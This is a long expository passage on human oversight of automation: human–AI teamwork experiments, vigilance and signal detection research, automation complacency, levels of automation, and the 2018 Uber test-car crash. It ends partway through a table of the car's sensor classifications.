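None of this means that working with a language model is a bad idea. For *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble, 776 of whom provided complete data, to work alone or in a pair, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Everyone spent a day on a real product problem from their own business unit, and expert evaluators rated the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

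Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with the assistant did about as well as two people without it. The assistant also supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have contributed. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. The benefit to pairs is less certain, because pairs with AI did not score reliably higher than pairs without it.

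Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, compare this experiment with a less encouraging result from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who combined 106 studies and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Tasks that involved creating content showed gains. The studies are older than today's agents, so the average is weak evidence of how a current model would do, but the contrast with the Procter & Gamble experiment still needs explaining.

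How well a human–AI team appears to perform depends largely on what a study compares it with. Suppose a person scores 60 on some task, an AI system scores 80, and the two together score 75. The team scores 15 points more than the person alone but 5 points less than the AI alone. Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared people using AI with people working without it, but did not test the AI alone. Testing it alone would have been informative, since many participants kept more than three-quarters of the assistant's sentences in their final proposals. Collaborative Gym did compare joint work with an agent working alone, and joint work did better, but on tasks where the person knew things that the agent could not look up.

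How much an assistant helps also depends on the task. Somebody writing a proposal can take one good idea from an assistant and ignore four bad ones, but somebody choosing between her own answer and the machine's gains only if she can tell which is right. The Procter & Gamble experiment involved some of each, because participants came up with five ideas and then chose one to develop. AI improved the ideas, but participants with AI picked their own best idea about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for pairs without AI. The better ideas more than made up for the poorer choices, but that might not happen in a job that consists mostly of choosing.

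The assistant also had an easier role than a coding agent. It produced text when asked, and a person read that text before anything else happened. If it misunderstood a request, the mistake probably wasted a paragraph and required another prompt. The agents in Tang and colleagues' logs were editing files and running commands, so a misunderstanding could become part of the project before the developer saw it.

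The way people organise their work can cancel out the benefit of a text assistant. Farach and colleagues at Microsoft ran an experiment with 194 pairs of employees at the clothing retailer Gap, all of whom had Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Half the pairs could use it however they liked to write a one-page plan. The others had to discuss the plan on a video call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript. These pairs handed in far fewer documents, and those were of lower quality.

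The comparison is weak because every pair with the protocol worked in the afternoon and every pair without it worked in the morning, and because a language model graded the documents. Also, only 37 of the 165 participants whom the researchers could classify followed the protocol. Another 77 couldn't meet their partner on the call, and 51 met but didn't use Copilot together.

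## The clock test: why detection falls when watching is the whole job

Bainbridge's claim that people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour comes from research that began in the Second World War. British aircrew were searching the Bay of Biscay for German submarines, which appeared as small blips on a radar screen. The crews were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth in 1943 to find out why. The radar operators only had to watch the screen and report what they saw, whereas the gamers and programmers in the last two sections shared a task with a machine.

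### Mackworth's clock

For his laboratory version of the radar watch, Mackworth used an unmarked white dial with a black pointer that moved around it in steps, one per second. *Vigilance* (See, 2014) reports that each step was normally 0.3 inches, but occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches. The watcher had to press a key at every double jump. Gizmodo reports about 12 double jumps per half-hour, while *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives 12 in 20 minutes. By either count, no more than one step in a hundred was a signal. Nothing warned that one was coming, though people could see a double jump clearly enough when they were expecting it.

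The longest clock test sessions lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review written with tank crews in mind. This decline is called the vigilance decrement, and researchers have since found it in tasks that use sound and touch as well as sight.

Mackworth also tried several ways of preventing the decline in detection. A half-hour break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. In another version, people watched the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. The only message came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. Detections then rose sharply, although waiting for the call had lowered performance overall. A third group also had a display of an aircraft that would supposedly enter a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told them to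 be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a history of the field, treats the telephone call as a helpful interruption, like the rest break. The failure of the danger-zone warning supports this, but the call both interrupted people and encouraged them, so it can't show which helped. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decrement. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. As time went on, they missed more double jumps and reacted more slowly to the light, but a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

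Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, tried to measure the decline across 37 studies. He saw no pattern in the combined results until he grouped the studies by how many signals people caught early on. On average, detection fell by about 10 percentage points, with half of the drop in the first 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. It fell further when people had to track a moving object by eye, which Teichner attributed to visual fatigue. These averages are rough because few of the studies had properly measured detection before the watch began. Teichner used the best score from the first half-hour instead, and people usually fall short of their best score later even if their attention has not declined.

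### How a careful observer can miss nine signals in ten

Vigilance researchers took up signal detection theory in the early 1960s. The theory separates misses where the signal looked just like everything else from misses where it looked slightly odd but the person decided not to report it.

In the theory, every event leaves the observer with an impression of some strength. Impressions vary, so an ordinary step of the pointer sometimes looks a little long and a double jump sometimes looks a little short. In the standard version, the strengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 for ordinary events and d′ (pronounced "d-prime") for signals. The value of d′ is the observer's sensitivity, or how well the observer can tell signals from ordinary events. The criterion is how strong an impression has to be before the observer reports a signal. A stricter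 criterion means fewer false alarms and more misses.

An observer who wants to minimise the expected cost of mistakes should set the criterion at

criterion = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(non-signals / signals) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose sensitivity is 2, which See's scale classes as moderately difficult. If half of all events are signals and both mistakes cost the same, the logarithm is zero and the criterion is 1, halfway between the two averages. If only 1 percent of events are signals, non-signals outnumber them 99 to 1, and the criterion rises to 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3. This is well above the strength of an average signal. If a miss then costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the criterion falls to 1 + ln(99/50)/2, or about 1.34.

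| Share of events that are signals | Cost of a miss | Signals caught | Non-signals reported | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Same as a false alarm | 84% | 16% | 84% |
| 1% | Same as a false alarm | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 1% | 50 times a false alarm | 74% | 9% | 8% |

The observer's eyesight and effort are the same in every row. In 10,000 events with 100 signals, the observer in the middle row catches about 10 signals and raises 5 false alarms, making about 95 mistakes. With the criterion kept at 1, the observer would catch 84 signals but raise nearly 1,600 false alarms. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the observer is right to miss about 90 signals, and need not be lazy or inattentive to do so.

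In most real watches, a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, so the bottom row is closer to what an employer wants. But in that row, the observer raises about 12 false alarms for every signal caught. Each one may annoy a colleague or hold up a queue, while the observer may never hear about the misses, so the consequences the observer feels can be closer to those in the middle row. Rewards shift people's behaviour to some extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted.

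### Rare targets in baggage and X-rays

People searching images for a target miss more of them when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) recounts a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues that used an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The effect matters because real targets are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) notes that three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

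Security screening differs from watching the clock because the image stays on the screen until the searcher moves on, so a moment's inattention matters less. People still miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because they adopt a stricter criterion and report fewer targets of any kind, real or imagined. But they also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (2019) describes evidence that they look directly at fewer objects in each image and are quicker to answer that nothing is there. A screener who never looked at the knife has missed it whatever their criterion. Approving a coding agent's requests is more like screening than like watching the clock, because each request waits for the developer's answer.

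Professionals also miss targets more often when they are rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites experiments with trained radiologists and airport screeners, and others in which drivers were less likely to notice hazards that had become rare. Failures at real checkpoints are harder to interpret. See mentions undercover tests at Newark airport in 2006 in which screeners failed 20 out of 22, but the agents had hidden some of the weapons under clothing or a bandage, so rarity is only one possible reason.

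The effect has been hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only interrupting the normal work with bursts of images in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right helped. These bursts also increased false alarms.

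Planting test images among the real ones works on a similar principle. Airports can use software that inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether they caught it. Signal detection theory suggests why this should help. Suppose test images raise the share of signals from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the observer from the example above can't tell them from real ones. With equal costs, the best criterion falls from 3.3 to about 2.1. The observer then catches 46 percent of real signals instead of 10 percent, but false alarms rise from about 1 in 2,000 ordinary events to 1 in 56.

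So planted images can make people more willing to report a target without making them better at recognising one. They also take time that could go to something else, such as a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted images did not improve sensitivity in mammogram screening over having two people screen each case. Researchers are still looking for remedies that take less time. The 2025 article on motivation and feedback found that intrinsic motivation and false feedback each reduced the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined earlier experiments to examine how feedback shifts the criterion.

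### What changes during a watch

The prevalence effect depends on how rare targets are, but in a clock test detections can fall over two hours even when the signal rate stays the same. One explanation is that people take time to learn the rate. Teichner complained that experimenters usually gave a short practice session with far more signals than the watch itself. Someone who expects that many signals will start the watch with too lenient a criterion for reporting them, then tighten it as fewer appear. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supported this account. If it is right, part of the decline in detections comes from people sensibly correcting a criterion that was too lenient.

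The alternative is that people become worse at telling signals from other events. Two studies published in 1963 had conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that the criterion became stricter while sensitivity stayed the same. Jane Mackworth and her colleague Taylor found that sensitivity fell when people watched a clock hand that swept steadily and occasionally paused, a task that demanded more continuous attention.

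To reconcile such results, Raja Parasuraman proposed in the late 1970s that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listened either for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, which requires no memory of earlier sounds, or for a tone slightly louder than usual, which requires remembering the usual loudness. Sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Hits and false alarms declined in all four combinations of task and rate, as one would expect if listeners adopted a stricter criterion, but sensitivity declined only for the louder tone at the faster rate.

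In 1995, See and colleagues challenged this account. They combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity had fallen in the vast majority of them, including many that didn't fit Parasuraman's description. Thomson and colleagues later argued that many of these losses came from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. People watching for rare signals make very few false alarms. Suppose someone makes none in the first or second half-hour, while hits fall from ten to eight. A stricter criterion could easily produce these numbers, because false alarms can't fall below zero. But researchers using the usual formula would take the unchanged false alarms as evidence that the criterion hasn't moved, and so would attribute the lost hits to sensitivity.

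To test this, Thomson's group had people watch a stream of words and respond to any that named a four-legged creature. For some participants, the other words all named ordinary objects, while for the rest they included some creatures without four legs, which produced more false alarms. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers counted every word. But when they compared only the four-legged creatures with the other creatures, sensitivity no longer fell, and the only change left was a stricter criterion for responding.

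Critics, including Fraulini and colleagues, replied that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree, and consider it unwarranted to reject every reported loss of sensitivity. But they accept that low false-alarm rates and periods when the observer isn't attending at all can each create an apparent loss.

These lapses are a separate kind of failure, and researchers can look for them by varying signal strength. An observer with a stricter criterion mostly misses weak signals, while one whose mind has wandered misses even the most obvious ones. One study using this method found evidence of a loss of sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when other researchers applied the method to data from a large study that had seemed to show a loss of sensitivity, the evidence pointed to lapses instead. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) recommends against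 relying on the detection rate alone and describes a task designed to separate sensitivity from the criterion.

When designing a watch, the right remedy depends on why detection falls. Planted signals or a change in the penalties may fix an overly strict criterion for reporting a signal, but do little for somebody who has stopped looking and needs a break or an interruption. Clearer signals are the obvious remedy for a real loss of sensitivity.

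### Why people stop attending

In 2014, See considered resource theory the best-supported explanation for the decline in detection. It holds that attention draws on a limited resource that watching uses up faster than the brain can restore it. Joel Warm, Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued for this view in 2008, describing vigilance as hard and stressful mental work. As the theory predicts, detection declines more steeply when events come faster. People also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, which denies them short rests. Brain scans show that blood flow changes as detection declines. But researchers disagree about what the resource physically is. Mackworth's result is also hard to reconcile with the theory, because a telephone call gives the resource no time to recover.

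Others have argued that watching demands too little to hold people's attention, so they start thinking about something else. This fits several experiments in which people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for hours with little or no decrement, although they missed plenty of signals throughout. But in another experiment, monitoring three displays made the decrement worse. Boredom also doesn't easily explain why detection gets worse when events come faster, or why the decrement disappeared in an experiment where long practice had made detection automatic, which should have made the task even duller.

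Another possibility is that people get worse at keeping their attention on the task, even though their supply of attention lasts. This combines parts of the other two theories, since controlling attention takes effort and attention drifts to other thoughts when control fails. It also explains why brief interruptions help. Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras argued in 2011 that people gradually lose focus on a goal they pursue without a pause, and that briefly setting the goal aside restores that focus. A phone call could therefore help without replenishing the supply of attention.

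Opportunity-cost theories are based on the fact that attention has other uses. A person watching a clock could be planning dinner, and looking away for a few seconds will almost never cause them to miss a signal. Robert Kurzban and colleagues proposed a general version in 2013, in which the feeling of effort reflects the value of whatever else the person could be doing. This would explain why people detect more when signals are frequent. But Mackworth's warning about the danger zone should have made watching seem more valuable, and it had no effect. The submarine hunters also had good reason to keep looking. A supporter could reply that any single glance at the radar was still unlikely to reveal a submarine, but this makes the theory hard to test unless researchers can measure how much a glance is worth to the person.

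Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation is partly true and that several causes usually operate at once. This is plausible, because "the decrement" covers several different changes in behaviour. Observers who learn the true signal rate can adopt a stricter criterion without becoming less attentive, whereas lapses need an explanation such as failing control. None of the theories gives good reason to blame missed signals on people not caring enough.

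### How well the clock predicts real watches

See concludes that more realistic studies have not departed significantly from the traditional laboratory findings, but the evidence in her review is more mixed. In a study at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, researchers inserted simulated aircraft into the live picture that operators used to identify planes entering Canadian airspace. Time on watch had no overall effect. Performance declined over the watch only on the midnight shift, when sleepiness is an obvious contributor.

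Ships' officers in a realistic bridge simulator had slower reactions and more lapses at the end of each four-hour watch than at the beginning. But the researchers measured this with a separate vigilance test before and after the watch, so the result doesn't show how many ships the officers would have missed. In another study, 42 camera operators looked for four kinds of behaviour in 90 minutes of video from diamond-processing plants. About 23 percent lost concentration in the first half-hour, 60 percent in the second and 50 percent in the third. This fits the laboratory finding that attention declines early, though an operator who loses concentration doesn't necessarily miss an incident.

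Real watches can also have far fewer signals than Mackworth's test. Sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything important, according to See, whereas the clock produced a signal every few minutes. If people become stricter about what they report when signals are rare, laboratory tests may understate the problem. They may also overstate it, because most use people with little practice and signals that last an instant. Many modern alarms stay on until somebody responds, and professionals can often walk around, talk or share the work. The tests are therefore better evidence that unbroken watching is risky than of how many signals a particular operator will miss after a given time.

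The clock test does not explain every monitoring failure. The vigilance decrement explains little about the crash of Asiana Flight 214, for example, although See includes it in a table of real-world vigilance failures. The pilots were busy flying the approach, and they neglected the airspeed because they trusted the autothrottle to control it.

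## Laboratory studies of people monitoring automation

In 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed while taking off from Detroit, and only one person on board survived. The crew had not set the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that provide extra lift at low speed. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, point out that the crew relied on an automatic system to warn them of this mistake. The system had failed, and they did not check the wing settings themselves.

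Monitoring automation differs from watching Mackworth's clock because the machine has usually dealt with any problem before the person looks. A check nearly always shows that everything is fine, and the person often has other work to do. Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its real failure rate warrants. By 1976, NASA's manual for classifying incident reports defined complacency, but as a state of mind, a self-satisfied assumption that all was well. No experiment had yet shown that complacency made people miss failures.

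### A steady machine and a changeable one

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues had 24 adults do a simplified version of a pilot's work on a computer. The participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep the two main ones at the right level. Meanwhile, a program monitored four gauges for temperature and pressure.

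A pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from its normal position sixteen times in every ten minutes. Usually the program detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the program missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to press the right key. The researchers told participants to focus on the tracking and the fuel, and warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

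For some participants, the program was equally reliable throughout. It caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block or 9 in every block, leaving the rest to the person. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. The researchers expected people with a steady program to form an opinion of it early and then stop questioning it.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ reliably. In every later block, people with the changeable program caught more of the failures, and their detection rate passed 80 percent after the fourth block. The detection rate of people with the steady program stayed low. Later papers usually quote averages of 82 percent for the changeable program and 33 percent for the steady one. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the program off, so people had to catch every fault themselves. Those who had worked with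 the steady program improved but did not catch up with the other group.

Surprisingly, people showed no clear difference in how well they detected the steady program's failures, whether it caught 14 faults or 9. Given the prevalence effect, they should have done better with seven failures to find than with two. People whose program missed nearly half the faults also had plenty of evidence that they should watch it. At these two levels, consistency seems to have mattered more than reliability. But real automation is usually far more reliable than either version, so the experiment is weak evidence that reliability never matters.

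Nobody would deliberately install a changeable program, but in this experiment a person working with one caught more faults in total than a person working with a steady program. By the averages above, the changeable program caught 11.5 of 16 faults and the person caught 82 percent of the other 4.5, for a total of 15.2. The better of the two steady programs caught 14 and the person caught a third of the other two, for a total of 14.7. A program that caught 99 percent of faults would beat both pairs even if nobody watched it. But that program could still stop working altogether, and Parasuraman and colleagues thought complacency might cause harm when that happened.

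The journal version, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), covers two experiments and 40 people. It reports that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the program's reliability varied. So participants could see the failures but missed them when other work competed for their attention. Removing the other work isn't a general remedy, because people who only watch also become less effective, as the clock test showed. It would also defeat the usual purpose of automation, which the National Academies review describes as letting people do something else.

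### How often a person ought to look

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed failures alone don't show that anyone was complacent. Someone with three jobs who looks at the gauges once every 30 seconds will catch only about one in three faults that last 10 seconds, however carefully they look. If this is the best way to divide their time, they miss faults because they have three jobs. By Moray's standard, people are complacent only if they look less often than an optimal observer would.

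In the 1992 experiment, people with the changeable program caught many more failures, and their tracking and fuel management were no worse. So the others could apparently have watched the gauges more closely without neglecting their other tasks. But we can't infer from this what an optimal observer would have done, because the researchers never specified how serious a missed fault was compared with a wandering target or a low tank.

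Later experimenters measured what people looked at. Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) studied air traffic controllers using a program that warned of aircraft on conflicting paths. When the program failed to warn of a conflict, the controllers who missed it had looked at the radar less than those who caught it. Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) came closer to what Moray asked for. Their participants supervised a simulated life-support system in which a program diagnosed faults, and the researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify each diagnosis. Participants typically checked fewer readings than that. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses in training checked more than those who had only heard that the program could be wrong.

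Even this doesn't settle the matter, since fully checking every diagnosis may waste time if the program is nearly always right. How an employer should respond to missed failures depends on why people miss them. Experiencing failures in training may help people who look too rarely. Those who already divide their time sensibly need less other work or a better alarm, and it would be unfair to blame them for carelessness.

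### From doing the task to watching it

People who notice a failure then have to take over. Those who were not doing the task themselves are slower and worse at both noticing the failure and taking over, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied this by having people choose routes for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a decision.

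One laboratory study compared five ways of dividing route decisions between a person and a program. At one extreme the person decided alone, and at the other the program did. In the other three, the program offered advice, proposed a decision that the person had to approve, or carried out its decision unless the person vetoed it. The program then failed, and people had to choose routes by themselves.

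People with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. With the program in charge, they could still report the basic facts on the screen, but they understood less about what those facts meant for the journey. This loss of understanding was greatest under full automation and smaller when people kept some control.

Inattention doesn't easily explain this pattern, because people who had stopped looking should also have missed the basic facts. The screen also showed the same information in each arrangement. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive information processing. Kaber and Endsley describe a passive processor as someone who observes another controller's actions and accepts or rejects them, without planning, choosing or carrying out anything.

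Consider a woman who has to choose between a motorway and a coast road, both with some traffic.

1. To choose, she has to work out what each delay would do to her arrival time. If a program recommends the motorway, she can read the same traffic figures and agree because nothing looks wrong. She has no choice to make, so she never has to relate the figures to her goal.
2. Her choice contains a prediction, for example that she will cross the bridge by noon. If she is still in a queue at noon, she knows that she misjudged something. Without a prediction of her own, she may see the queue and learn nothing from it.
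3. She also finds out what her own actions do. When she leaves the motorway and loses another ten minutes, she learns something about the side roads. If the program makes the detour, she sees the delay, but it is less clear to her what caused it.

When the program fails, the woman who had been choosing for herself already has most of what she needs for the next decision, while the woman who had been agreeing with the program's choices must first work out what the figures mean. She is in a similar position to Bainbridge's plant operator, who has to take over suddenly.

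The experiment supports this account mainly by ruling out others, and it did not test the three steps separately. Endsley treats the loss of feedback as a separate cause in a presentation for her consultancy, SA Technologies. The distinction matters when the machine has physically changed the feedback, for example by removing the forces a pilot would have felt through the controls. A designer could restore those forces without giving the pilot any decisions to make.

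*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (2021) discusses another proposed mechanism, that operators lose the feeling of controlling events through their own actions. Mind wandering may also contribute, and it need not come from trusting the machine. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2018) found that mind wandering did not depend on the automation's reliability, although it did affect people's engagement in the task.

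Waiting itself may also contribute to the problem. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) had 12 volunteers supervise a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot made a significant change to the altitude, speed, heading or flaps. The volunteers had to accept or reject each change, which was correct if it went in the same direction as the one before, such as an increase in speed after an increase in altitude.

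People responded more slowly after longer waits, by about a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest. Their eyes also moved around the display less in the four seconds before a change if the wait had been long. Over the whole session, people blinked more often and for longer, but their responses did not slow down. Ficarella and colleagues take this as evidence that attention drifting during a wait is different from losing alertness over an hour or more.

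The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of this idea. After a longer wait, people had to remember the direction of the last change for longer, which could slow them down even if they were fully engaged. The researchers also left out trials with no response, which would have included any in which people were too inattentive to notice a change. The 90 percent accuracy they report, which did not depend reliably on the wait, is therefore weak evidence about how often people missed changes.

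### Levels of automation

If passive watching causes the trouble, designers might avoid it by automating only part of a task. Levels of automation specify how a task is divided between the person and the machine. Kaber and Endsley use ten levels, which divide four functions: monitoring (reading the displays), generating (thinking of options), selecting (choosing one), and implementing (carrying it out).

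| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
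| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students tried these levels in a game where coloured boxes moved at different speeds towards the centre of a screen. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and lost points for each one that got through. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. In some trials, the automation failed three times and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In others, the researchers froze the game and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

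While the automation worked, the best level of automation depended on the measure. Students dealt with the most boxes at levels 2 and 3, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when the computer also helped generate options. The number of boxes that got through was highest under manual control and fell as the level of automation rose.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) reports that people benefited most from automation that carried out the task, but recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying it out themselves. Situation awareness was higher when the computer selected the option, which fits poorly with the theory of passive processing, since selecting is an active part of the job. Perhaps people with fewer decisions to make had more time to look at the rest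 of the screen.

Other evidence on intermediate levels of automation was also mixed. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes a common assumption that a medium degree of automation would provide most of the benefits and still keep people in the loop, which only a few studies had tested systematically. The National Academies review concludes that intermediate levels improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem.

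Some researchers reject such scales altogether. The National Academies review summarises their argument that a scale encourages designers to treat people and machines as interchangeable and to fix the division of work in advance. Endsley and Kaber reply that levels can change during a task, and that designers have to decide who does what in any case. The ten levels at least make "partly automated" more precise, although two systems at the same level may still differ greatly in how clearly they show what they are doing.

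### The lumberjack pattern

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). With a higher degree of automation, human–machine teams performed better in routine operation, and the people had less work. But situation awareness was lower, and performance was worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack pattern, after the saying that bigger trees fall harder.

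The harms were most likely where automation selected actions rather than only analysing information. *Automation in Human-Machine Networks* (2017) cites the same meta-analysis as evidence that automation limited to gathering and analysing information usually improves routine performance without making failures worse. This fits the route experiment, because a person who receives a good summary of the traffic still has to choose a road. Such automation can still be unsafe, since a wrong summary can mislead someone who is actively choosing.

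The pattern is a trade-off, so more automation can still be safer overall. Suppose a higher level of automation prevents one accident in every thousand routine operations and causes one extra accident in every ten failures. If it fails once in a thousand operations, it prevents about ten times as many accidents as it causes. At one failure in ten operations, the ratio is roughly reversed. The designer needs to know both the failure rate and how much harm a bad takeover does, and failure rates in unfamiliar conditions are hard to know in advance.

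Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning challenged the pattern in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). They tested professional operators in a realistic nuclear control-room simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off. They argued that results from simple laboratory tasks may not apply to complex work. This is plausible, because a student playing a game for ten minutes lacks the years of training, written procedures and colleagues that could help a professional recover from a failure.

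Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the lumberjack pattern. They considered the automation unsuitable for such a test and pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance. They also criticised how it assessed situation awareness, and thought it might have had too few participants to detect an effect. They argued that the operators' own ratings supported the pattern.

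The missing measure is a serious problem because the study could examine only one side of the trade-off. If the study had too few participants, its failure to find an effect would also be unconvincing. These criticisms weaken the evidence against the pattern in control rooms, but they aren't evidence that it occurs there. The pattern is well supported in the laboratory, but its size in professional settings is uncertain.

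### Giving the task back for a while

In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a version of Bainbridge's advice about regular manual control, with the same combination of tracking, fuel management and automated gauges. People worked for three half-hour sessions. In the middle of the second, one group had to watch the gauges without the program for ten minutes before it took over again. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly had to do this. The remaining participants had the program throughout.

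All participants detected few of the program's failures in the first 40 minutes. The two groups that then did the task manually for ten minutes caught reliably more failures afterward than the people who did not. The manual work took little time, but the experiment lasted only an hour and a half, too short to show how often a person on a full shift would need a turn. The cause of the improvement is also unclear. Doing the task may have restored people's understanding of the gauges, or it may simply have reminded them that the gauges mattered.

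Frequent switching could cause trouble if people are slow to readjust. The 1992 report includes an experiment on this, again with 24 adults. In three of its four groups, a program did one of the three tasks for ten minutes between two ten-minute periods of manual work, and the cycle repeated four times. People did no reliably worse when they got the task back, though ten minutes was probably too short for them to lose any skill. While the program had the task, they did better at some of the other tasks, but practice reduced this advantage. They also reported only 25 to 50 percent of the small deviations that the researchers built into the automated task, so they were not supervising it closely.

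The National Academies review cites more recent work in which alternating between manual and automated control reduced workload and helped people retain their skills. It also reports a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley that varied the level of automation and the time spent under it. The level mainly affected situation awareness, while the time mainly affected workload. Scheduling manual periods alone may therefore leave people with a poor understanding of what the machine does in between.

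In adaptive automation, the machine decides when to switch a task between itself and the person, for example when the person's performance drops, while in adaptable automation the person decides and can prepare for the change. A 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, summarised in the National Academies review, found that people generally performed better and had a lower workload when they made the decision themselves, though few studies had compared the two. But a person may be too busy to hand over a task when doing so would help most, and a complacent person has no obvious reason to ask for a task back.

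## The 2018 Uber test-car death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Rafaela Vasquez's job in the driver's seat was to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down.

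### What the software detected

The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software classified her from then on and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Car's speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
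|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
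| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

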